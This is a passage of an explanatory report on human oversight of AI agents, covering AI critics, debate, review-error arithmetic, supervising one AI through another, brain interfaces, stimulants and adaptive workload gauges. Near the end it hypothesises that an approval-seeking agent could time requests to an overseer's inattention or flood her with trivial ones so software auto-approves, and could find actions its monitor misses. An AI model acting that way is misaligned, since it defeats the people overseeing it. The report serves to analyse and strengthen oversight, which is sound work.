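An AI critic looks for faults in another AI's work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which trained critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, so human involvement helped in this case.

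False alarms remain a problem. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct work. Making the reviewer give its reasoning before its verdict helped most. But in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), reviewers that had to explain and repair faults wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs, compared with 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. For 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, that means two extra false alarms, but also about nine repairs that pass the tests. The repairs are worth the extra false alarms as long as someone has time to check them.

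In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent attacks it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using unfamiliar scientific topics on which about half the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, assigned to argue for either the true or the false answer, produced no improvement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found a gain from debate, of 6.9% on claims about COVID-19.

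These gains are real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss. Each of Carro's debates could also run to 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read. That is practical for a database migration but not for a hundred requests an hour. And accuracy did not improve when Jain and colleagues showed raters two opposing arguments about a sentence.

The design of the test also matters, because judges in debate experiments often face an adviser that is wrong half the time, whereas a useful AI is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and an invented language, and told them that the AI was correct most of the time. After questioning it for about seven minutes per question, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its first answer.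 Seeing arguments for both sides helped them on the questions the AI got wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

### Making the person judge first

Having people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's may keep it from swaying them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 doctors diagnosing written cases. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when the AI went first. Answering first took about a minute longer per case than seeing the AI's analysis first (688 seconds versus 631). Neither difference between the two AI orders, in score or in time, was significant.

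The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of the cases examined when it answered first, and in 48% when it had read the doctor's answer. Its second opinion then partly repeated the doctor's. The solution is to have both answer separately and then compare the results.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice then corrected 35 to 47% of their wrong diagnoses, but occasionally gave up correct ones. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 health-care studies in which doctors did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off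 decisions, making people judge first reduced over-reliance more reliably than giving them explanations, but that three methods of forcing people to think failed with 373 people assessing the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods that work best also tend to annoy people most, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

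Judging first may be most valuable because it lets people record that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports two studies in which people without access to an AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. People almost never declined when they could ask an AI, and paying them for accuracy did not restore their willingness to decline. An engineer who doesn't know what a database contains shouldn't delete it, however sure the AI sounds. The system could ask her what the database contains before showing her the agent's reasons.

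### Counting the errors that remain

An aid can help a great deal while the person using it adds little. Suppose the engineer's agent takes 10,000 actions and 200 of them (2%) are errors. If she reviews every action without the aid and catches half the errors, 100 remain, or 1% of all actions.

Now she gets an aid that flags 90% of the errors, so it flags 180 and misses 20. She wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct flags, which lets 9 errors through. Because she relies on the aid, she catches only 10% of the errors it missed, so another 18 get through. That leaves 27 errors, or 0.27%, compared with the 100 she would have left on her own. But if every flag had automatically stopped the action, only the aid's 20 misses would have remained, or 0.2%.

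In general, let *e* be the agent's error rate, *f* the share of errors that the aid flags, *w* the share of correct flags that the person wrongly dismisses, and *k* the share of the aid's misses that the person catches. The error rate that remains is:

e[fw + (1 − f)(1 − k)]

Stopping every flagged action leaves e(1 − f). The person therefore reduces the number of errors further only if:

(1 − f)k > fw

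Here the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.045, so she makes things worse. She would need to catch more than 45% of the errors the aid missed, but she has lost the habit of checking where it flags nothing. If she had kept her original 50% detection rate for those errors, 19 would have remained and she would have done better than the automatic stop.

This comparison leaves out false alarms. Suppose the aid also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct actions, or 490, and the engineer dismisses 90% of these flags. Assume also that each review takes a minute and that she blocks a correct action only if the aid has flagged it.

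| Arrangement | Errors left | Correct actions blocked | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews everything, with flags | 27 | 49 | 167 hours |
| She reviews only flagged actions | 29 | 49 | 11 hours |
| Every flag stops the action | 20 | 490 | None |

Reading all the unflagged actions takes her about 155 hours and catches two errors, so reviewing only the flagged ones is a better use of her time unless those two errors are extremely harmful. Compared with stopping every flagged action, her review lets through 9 more errors and 441 more correct actions. Ignoring the 11 hours it takes, the review is worthwhile if an error does less than 49 times as much harm as blocking a correct action. That may be true of restarts. For irreversible deletions, the company should stop every flagged action and let someone release it later.

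False alarms also change how people treat correct flags. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the software project curl stopped rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. If only 5% of the flags in the example were correct, the engineer would face 3,600 flags. If she grew so used to false alarms that she dismissed half of the correct flags, 108 errors would remain, more than without the aid.

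People sometimes dismiss good advice even without many false alarms. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet seeing its results did not improve their performance on average. They gave the AI too little weight. An employer therefore can't assume that over-reliance is the only problem, or that a 5% dismissal rate is pessimistic.

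### When the person still adds something

The engineer improves on a good aid when her errors differ from its errors. The Google DeepMind raters improved on theirs because they were better on the sentences that were hard for the AI. If the engineer catches only the faults the aid has already flagged, she adds nothing, however many she catches.

She may also know things that neither the agent nor the aid can look up, for example that auditors are coming on Monday, but this advantage can shrink. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people questioning an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Part of that success probably came from people who already knew some answers and accepted the AI's on the rest. This strategy will work less well as models learn more of what people know.

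People don't need to be more accurate than an AI to have authority over goals. In the Microsoft research, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two of the twelve participants noticed. A critic can't tell whether that assumption is wrong unless somebody says where the family lives. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw partial results. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences. The engineer's company can decide to keep old customer records even if every AI model predicts the company will never use them.

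An aid can support this by pointing out choices as well as errors. For example, it could ask, "This deletes files that nobody has opened for a year; do you want to keep any for legal reasons?" That question is more useful than a green tick because the answer has to come from her.

### Supervising one AI through another

The better an aid works, the more the engineer depends on it. If the agent is too fast for her to follow and she sees only what a second AI flags, she is in practice supervising the second AI. She might use a third AI to check the second, but then she would have to trust the third.

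People are not especially good at supervising an AI judge. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They often noticed a problem without changing their own rating.

Adding a second AI helps if it misses different errors from the first. Two aids that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, leaving 2 of the 200 errors in the example. If they had the same blind spots, they would still miss 20. *Refute-or-Promote* reports an extreme case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some explicitly told to find objections, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

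Carro and colleagues found a similar problem in panels of AI judges. When all the judges were copies of one model, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, and they abandoned correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve panels of identical models. Different models can still share training data and mistakes, so an employer has to measure their independence, for instance by planting errors and counting how many both miss.

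The OpenSSL case also suggests how to end the regress. Where possible, the last check should be an actual test instead of another model's assessment. For example, before deleting a database, the system can restore the backup on a spare server and count the records. The engineer can understand that result without trusting any AI's account of it.

She also needs to know what errors the aid misses. In the example, 20 errors remain among 9,330 unflagged actions. A random sample of 100 has only a 19% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check about 1,300 actions, which would take about 22 hours even if she recognised every error she saw. She can measure such rare failures with less checking by planting errors, provided they resemble the ones the agent really makes.

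With these safeguards, supervising through a second AI can be reasonable. The engineer can't review the agent's actions as fast as it takes them, but before she relies on the aid, she can test it on cases where she knows the answer. A ship's crew relies on radar in much the same way, without checking every echo by eye. The aid's task is also narrower than the agent's, since recognising a dangerous deletion is usually easier than running a company's servers.

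Unlike a radar's targets, an agent that optimises for approval may find actions that its monitor fails to flag, and past tests of the monitor wouldn't reveal this. Oversight may also become less reliable as agents become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments on four oversight games in which weaker systems supervised stronger ones. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

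A shared aid can also make reviewers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement, and agreement isn't necessarily a mistake. But if an employer asks a second engineer to confirm a deletion, and both engineers read the same AI summary, the second check may catch few errors that the first missed. One of them should see the raw command and the test results before the summary.

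The case for using a second AI as an aid is therefore strongest where people can still establish the right answer, even if it takes them a day, because they can keep testing the aid as the agent changes. If people can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, they can't measure how many errors the aid misses, and adding another layer of AI supervision doesn't solve that problem.

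## Can brain interfaces or stimulation make the overseer faster?

Decision aids reduce what the engineer has to read, but they don't make her read, think or answer faster. Some researchers and companies have tried to speed up these steps by using a viewer's brain response to sort pictures, replacing the hand or voice with an implant, and improving attention with electric currents or drugs.

### Sorting pictures by brain response

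When someone watching a stream of pictures spots a rare one they are looking for, the voltage over the back of the head rises briefly about 300 milliseconds later. Researchers call this rise the *P300*. It is one of the strongest responses EEG can detect, and *EEGNet* (2016) notes that it gets stronger as targets get rarer.

Image triage uses the P300 to search satellite photographs and other large collections, which grow faster than the few skilled analysts can examine them. *The Analytic Bilinear Discrimination of Single-Trial EEG Signals in Rapid Image Triage* describes software that cuts a large image into small ones and flashes them one after another to an analyst. In *Fuzzy Decision-Making Fuser (FDMF) for Integrating Human-Machine Autonomous (HMA) Systems*, five pictures appeared every second, or 3,000 in ten minutes. The software scores how closely the half-second to one second of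 EEG after each picture resembles the viewer's response to known targets. The analyst then examines the highest-scoring pictures closely.

The method is only slightly faster than a hand response. In *Development of a Game with a Purpose* (2019), the brain response peaked about 400 milliseconds after a target appeared, and players squeezed a switch at about 500. The main advantage is that the pictures can run without pauses. At five pictures a second, a slightly early or late squeeze could be matched to the wrong picture, while the brain response follows the picture at a steadier interval.

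Gerson, Parra and Sajda tested the method in 2006 with five people, who saw ten pictures a second. After the software sorted a sequence of 2,500 pictures by brain response, 92% of the targets were among the first 250. Watching the sequence takes just over 4 minutes. If an analyst then spends three seconds on each of the first 250 pictures, the whole search takes about 17 minutes, compared with 125 minutes for examining every picture at that pace, but it misses 8% of the targets. If 50 of the pictures contained a target, the analyst would find 46 of them and have to reject 204 false alarms.

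DARPA funded two projects based on this idea. In Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts, contractors reported that analysts searched satellite images several times faster than usual. The Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System was meant to help soldiers spot distant people and vehicles. A wide-angle camera and software picked out possible threats, and a soldier in an EEG cap viewed them in quick succession. DARPA announced in 2012 that the camera and software alone had raised 810 false alarms an hour, and that adding the soldier cut this to five. In a test with 2,304 target events an hour, the system recognised 91% of targets.

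That is an impressive reduction in false alarms, but at that rate the system would still miss about 207 events an hour. The comparison also doesn't show how much the EEG contributed, because a soldier who looked at the same pictures and pressed a button might have rejected most of the false alarms too, though more slowly.

### What a glance can catch

Triage suits targets that are rare, visible at a glance and known in advance. *Towards the automated localisation of targets in rapid image-sifting* puts the suitable proportion of targets at around 10%. *Analyzing P300 Distractors for Target Reconstruction* (2018) reports that pictures resembling a target can also evoke a P300, though a weaker one. This makes near misses harder to sort. People who have just spotted one target also often miss another that follows within half a second.

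Repeating a picture helps because the noise in the EEG differs from one showing to the next. In *Multirapid Serial Visual Presentation Framework for EEG-Based Target Detection*, Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2017) showed three pictures at once, with each target appearing three times. This improves detection without necessarily reducing the number of new pictures per second, but the viewer has to watch three places. Other researchers combine the EEG of several viewers, which requires more people.

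Computer vision has probably overtaken triage at finding most ordinary objects. In 2012, *Characterization and Robust Classification of EEG Signal from Image RSVP Events* justified the method partly by the low accuracy of computer recognition. Current AI models can search for a vehicle or a building from a written description and, unlike human viewers, don't need a rest after ten minutes. Manor, Mishali and Geva (2016) combined the two approaches in *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface*, using a network that analyses both the picture and the brain's response to it. The brain's response may still help when an analyst would recognise a target but couldn't describe it. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare the combination with a current vision model alone, the kind of comparison Vaccaro and colleagues made for other combinations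 of people and AI.

Little of the engineer's work comes in a form that suits this method. She can't judge a setup script in a fifth of a second, and a command that deletes the right folder on the wrong server looks almost the same as a correct one. She might be able to triage charts of server traffic, or screenshots of web pages that an agent has changed. The biologists' plot of a fly's front legs would be a good candidate, since the error was visible at a glance. Even there, the EEG would only flag plots for a second look, and whether a brain response counts as the overseer's decision is a separate question.

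### Speaking and typing through an implant

Implants address the other end of the task, communicating the person's answer. The best ones record brain cells in the area that controls movement while the user tries to speak or type, and software works out the intended words from that activity.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest record of everyday use. The participant, a 45-year-old man, is paralysed and can barely speak because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He used a speech implant with 256 electrodes at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and kept a full-time job. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. By his own strict ratings, the software got 53.3% of the sentences completely right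 without correction, he corrected another 12.9%, and 26.1% were mostly right.

Accuracy was higher when he repeated sentences from a screen. It exceeded 99% at 30.6 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud, and reached 96.5% at 49.7 words a minute when he moved his face silently. He found silent speech less tiring.

Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, decoded attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout instead. The faster of their two participants reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that he started at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice, without a change in the decoder's design. The other participant reached 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia.

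In October 2026, Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the company did not describe the task or give long-term results. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (老孙去也, 2026) points out that it is also unclear whether 75 was an average or a peak.

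| Method | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | |
| Speech implant, own words at home (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 46.7% of sentences not fully right at first |
| Speech implant, copying silently (Card and colleagues) | 49.7 | 3.5% of words |
| Speech implant, copying aloud (Card and colleagues) | 30.6 | Under 1% of words |
| Speech implant, first week (Neuralink) | 75 | 5.8% of words |
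| Typing implant, faster participant (Jude and colleagues) | 22 | 1.6% of words |

The figures for conversation and smartphones come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Nature Asia puts the typing implant at 81% of an able-bodied smartphone user's speed, which implies that the smartphone user types about 27 words a minute, slower than the one in the table.

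The participants had lost the ability to speak or type, and such an implant could let an engineer with similar paralysis supervise an agent that she otherwise couldn't. But an engineer who can speak would gain no speed from one. A 30-word instruction takes 11 seconds to say aloud at conversational speed, 24 seconds at Neuralink's rate and 32 seconds at the rate Card's participant averaged.

Errors also matter more in commands than in conversation, because a listener can guess what a garbled sentence meant, but a server may execute a garbled command as written. If each word has a 96.5% chance of being right and errors are independent, a ten-word command has a 70% chance of being entirely right.

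Implants already match a mouse for pointing, but the evidence so far doesn't show them being much faster. Researchers measure pointing in *bits* per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. In 2017, three participants in a Stanford study reached between 1.4 and 3.7. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's figures of 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse and over 10 for one Neuralink participant.

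### The case for merging with AI

Neuralink's larger ambition is to help people keep up with AI. In an interview with Chinese state television in September 2026, Musk said that people communicate at about 100 bits a second at most, while computers exchange trillions. 每日经济新闻's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports his argument that, without a faster link, even a friendly AI would find talking to us like talking to a tree. In his view, any technology that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of people and machines. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports his 2024 prediction that Neuralink would "start vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude". He concedes that today's devices are far from the interface he has in mind, according to 快科技's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

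Merge Labs, a start-up that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, has the mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). The announcement promises an interface with "much higher bandwidth", but not that it will let people keep pace with AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* reports that the company raised $252 million and is still in an early research phase.

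People tell an AI only a small part of what they want, partly because writing it all down is slow. Meaningful control requires the agent to respond to the engineer's reasons, so a faster way to convey those reasons, as these plans propose, could improve control. She wouldn't have to match the agent's rate of output, just as a manager doesn't have to read every email her staff send.

But people often leave something out because they haven't thought of it. When the Microsoft agent wrongly assumed that a family lived outside Washington State, ten of the twelve participants didn't notice. Correcting the mistake would have taken one short sentence, and a faster link wouldn't have prompted anyone to write it.

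Some reported rates are much higher. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's implant transfers over 200 bits a second, more than 20 times the rate first reported for Neuralink's. The company measured this by playing sounds to sheep and identifying the sounds from their brain activity. This is a useful test of how much the device can record, but it didn't measure intentional communication. In September 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that its first human participant had used the implant to speak in her own words, including on a phone call with her grandchildren.

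### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a better brain interface won't help much if people form decisions slowly. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second in tasks as different as typing, memorising and playing video games.

Their method is to count how many distinguishable choices a person makes per second. For typing, the rate is:

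R = rH

Here *r* is the number of characters typed per second and *H* is the average information in each. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text carries about one bit per character because most letters are easy to guess from those before them, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. Pressing a key slightly harder adds no information because it doesn't change the text.

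People memorize at a similar rate. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one of them takes about 65 bits. A champion at solving the cube blindfolded studies it for around 5.5 seconds first, which works out to about 12 bits a second.

By the same method, a speech implant at 56 words a minute carries about 5 bits a second, and ordinary conversation carries about 13. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second. If that is right, the engineer's eyes already supply far more than she can act on, and an implant that fed her more data would only add to the backlog she has to process.

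The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. They argue that typing and puzzles involve choices from a small, fixed set, while running over rough ground requires the brain to control many muscles continuously. Zheng and Meister's method counts little of that activity. This is a good objection to treating 10 bits per second as the speed of the whole brain, but it matters less for oversight, where the relevant output is the choice to approve, refuse or investigate.

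Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all the estimates come from people using their bodies, so the brain might produce plans faster than hands and mouths can express them. The size of the difference is unknown, but Jiang doubts that it is orders of magnitude, because the brain evolved to control a body and its timing fits the body's.

Even if such a stream exists, the person still has to choose which parts to send. The brain prepares words that people then decide not to say, and it also responds to words they are only reading. An interface that picked up "delete" while the engineer silently read the agent's proposal might treat it as an order. To prevent this, she would have to confirm what the interface had decoded, which takes time. Jiang therefore expects real gains at first, from fewer errors and less effort, then smaller gains as the speed at which people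 can select and confirm becomes the limit.

### The link or the thinking?

The link hardly limits approvals. In Anthropic's figures, users approved 97% of permission prompts. An answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries 0.19 bits on average. If it takes 16 seconds, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the engineer sends about 0.012 bits a second, roughly an eight-hundredth of the rate Zheng and Meister think people can manage. The engineer spends the rest of the time reading and thinking.

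Let *q* be the share of her review time that she spends conveying the answer. If an interface makes that part *k* times faster, her overall speed increases by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − q) + q/k]

Suppose she spends 60 seconds on each request, 2 of them moving the mouse and clicking. An interface that eliminated those 2 seconds would make her 3.4% faster. At 54 requests an hour, the average wait in the queueing model would fall from 9 minutes to about 6.5. That gain is worthwhile, and it comes from her being close to her limit. At 1,200 requests an hour, she would review 62 of them instead of 60.

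A brain interface helps the overseer more when she has to write. If she spends half her time typing instructions, tripling her output speed makes her 1.5 times as fast overall. But speaking to the computer could bring a similar gain without surgery.

An interface might also help when the overseer has already made a single urgent decision and only needs to act on it. The game players' brain responses came about a tenth of a second before their hands moved. As with other ways of speeding up reactions, this helps only if the deadline falls within that tenth of a second.

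### Stimulating attention

Stimulation and drugs are meant to improve thinking itself. In *transcranial direct current stimulation* (tDCS), electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current, usually one or two milliamps, through part of the brain. The current may make brain cells slightly more or less likely to fire, but it doesn't directly make them fire.

A 2016 US Air Force experiment by Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of electrical brain stimulation on multitasking in bits per second. Ten people received two milliamps over the left front of the brain, and another ten received a sham treatment. As the tasks came faster, the sham group levelled off at about 1.0 bit per second and the stimulated group at about 1.3.

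If that 30% gain carried over to the engineer, her review time would fall from 60 seconds to 46, and her average wait at 54 requests an hour would fall from 9 minutes to under 2. But it is very uncertain that it would. Each group had only ten people, so a few naturally fast participants could account for much of the difference, and the tasks were more like a simple flight simulator than like reading code.

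The Air Force researchers also tested tired people. In a 2014 experiment by McIntire and colleagues, 30 people stayed awake for 30 hours and received tDCS, caffeine gum or neither. Stimulation prevented the usual decline on a vigilance test and left people feeling less tired than caffeine did. The test asked people to respond to a rare, simple signal, a pointer jumping too far. This is closer to an overseer's job than most tests are, but noticing the jump is much easier than noticing that a script deletes the wrong files.

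Evidence from other laboratories is less encouraging. In 2015, Horvath, Forte and Carter pooled studies of single tDCS sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any of the mental abilities they examined. Critics replied that the three researchers had left out many studies and combined others that were too different. The dispute arises partly because researchers use different currents, electrode positions and tasks, and because people's skulls differ. An employer can't assume that a result from one laboratory will hold for its own staff.

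### Stimulants

Caffeine and prescription stimulants have a better record with people who are short of sleep, and armed forces have given them to pilots on long missions. An engineer woken at three in the morning by an agent's requests would probably review them better after coffee.

The benefits are smaller for rested people. A 2020 meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness, improved healthy adults' mental performance by 0.12 standard deviations. Methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, improved it by 0.21 overall and by 0.42 on tests of sustained attention, which would put the average person on the drug ahead of about 66% of people on a placebo. The meta-analysis found no clear benefit from dextroamphetamine.

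That could be useful on a long, dull shift. But these were mostly short laboratory tests, and none of the experiments described here measured whether people caught more of an AI's rare mistakes. Greater alertness may not be enough. In the 1993 flight-simulator study, people missed the automation's failures while they were busy with other tasks, and a stimulant might only have made them put more effort into steering.

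Bowman and colleagues found something similar in 2023, when they tested 40 people on problems that take more thought than a vigilance test. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag of limited capacity. Each person tried the problems on each of three drugs (modafinil, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine) and on a placebo. On the drugs, they worked harder, spending longer and moving more items in and out of the bag, but their choices were less systematic and the final contents were worth slightly less. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate.

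## Who is deciding when the system reads and steers its overseer?

An adaptive system can change what the engineer sees and which decisions reach her, whereas a stimulant may change how she thinks but still lets her see every request. Suppose her gauge indicates overload one afternoon. Software hides the minor alerts, approves 12 restarts for her and leaves her to decide on one deletion, which she refuses. She goes home believing she supervised the agent all day, but for part of the afternoon the software decided whether she was fit to supervise and what she would supervise.

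This is more troubling if the agent, or software tied to it, makes those judgements, because the supervised system then influences how closely anyone supervises it. Whether the engineer felt in control that afternoon, whether she was, and whether anyone can fairly blame her for a bad restart are separate questions.

### Feeling in control

The *sense of agency* is a person's experience of causing an action and its effects. Psychologists can measure it by asking people about it directly or by having them estimate the delay between an action and its effect. People judge this delay to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when something else moves their body in the same way, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

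Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them experts at controlling an aircraft. Participants watched a simulated flight whose heading had to change when another aircraft blocked the path. With the least automation, they chose the new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. In other rounds, software chose the heading, chose and set it, or did everything while they watched. After each manoeuvre, a message told participants whether it had worked, and they estimated how long the message had taken to arrive (actually 0.75 to 2.25 seconds).

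With each step up in automation, the estimates grew longer and participants gave themselves less credit for causing the manoeuvre. They pressed the same button in three of the four conditions, but felt the action was less their own when software had chosen it. An engineer who only clicks "approve" is in a similar position.

The evidence is limited because automation made no significant difference to the estimates at the shortest delay, and because participants who only watched had no button press to time from, so they used a light and a sound instead. Berberian and colleagues also left open whether people who feel more in control perform better. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) describes a theory that they do, and that losing this feeling is one reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails.

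*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) reviews experiments in which people felt more agency when they had more alternatives, and less when they followed orders. People who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. These experiments involved orders between people, but an engineer who delegates to an AI agent may feel a similar loss of agency. A prompt that also lets her slow the agent or ask for a test might restore some of it.

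When people use a brain interface, their sense of control can differ greatly from their actual control. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021), Caspar, De Beir and colleagues had people move a robotic hand by imagining movements while an EEG cap recorded their brain activity. Participants felt less agency when they had less control over the hand. But *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015) found that people could feel strongly in control when the display corrected an action they had controlled poorly. Their sense of agency depended more on what they saw on the screen than on what their brain activity had achieved.

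A system that quietly fixed the engineer's mistakes could therefore make her feel more in control while she contributed less. Her employer has reason to care about that feeling, since it may affect how hard she tries, but it isn't proof that she controls anything.

### Being in control

Meaningful control requires the system to respond to the right human reasons. When a filter stands between the engineer and her agents, the agents may respond to the reasons of whoever configured the filter instead of hers.

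Suppose her gauge reads above 0.6 for 20 minutes of every hour and above 0.5 for 35 minutes. Her agents send 54 requests an hour at a steady pace. Two-thirds are routine, and software approves those whenever the gauge reads above a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.6, the software approves 12 requests an hour without her, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. At 0.5, it approves 168 a shift. An employer who wanted faster agents could get them by lowering the threshold, without changing her job title, her stop button or her formal authority.

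Liu and Xu write that a system undermines meaningful control if its algorithms overrule human adjustments. Here nothing overrules the engineer, because she never sees the question.

Hidden alarms, like those in the air traffic study, create the same problem. Even a sensible rule for hiding them can go wrong, as it did on Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the crew let the aircraft stall. The software treated readings at very low airspeeds as invalid, so it silenced the stall warning when the stall was severe. When a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again.

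A gauge can also give the agent information about its supervisor. Suppose the engineer catches 60% of dangerous requests when she is attentive and 10% when she isn't, and she is inattentive a quarter of the time. She catches 47.5% of dangerous requests if they arrive at random, but only 10% if they all arrive when she is inattentive.

If its training rewarded it for getting approvals, the agent could learn, without intending any harm, that requests succeed more often at certain gauge readings, just as it could learn which wording works. It could also learn to send a burst of trivial requests, which would raise the overseer's workload until the software took over the approvals. The agent might learn some of this from her response times alone, but a live reading of her attention would make it easier. This risk is hypothetical and resembles Conklin and colleagues' worry that an attacker could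 make a submarine crew appear busy.

### Answering for the result

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology by putting the blame on the nearest operator.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency pumps and over a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that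 the operators made the accident worse, but objects to an explanation that leaves out everyone who shaped what they could see and do.

In real cases, the overseer and the way the job is set up are often both at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for lacking an adequate way to address its drivers' automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but few people can do that job attentively for long.

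Sensors could make this kind of blame easier. If the engineer approved a disastrous deletion while she was overloaded and the gauge missed it, the log would record her as fit for work. If the gauge registered overload and she carried on, her employer could accuse her of ignoring a warning. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for the decisions she had the time and information to make, and whoever set the threshold responsible for the restarts it allowed.

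European law may not divide responsibility this way. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The engineer's employer controls much of that context, including her workload and the threshold.

### When a brain response counts as a decision

*Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* (2021) concludes that people can't use a passive interface, such as a workload gauge, to act intentionally. If a gauge transfers the engineer's tasks to software when her mental workload is high, that workload doesn't count as her authorisation.

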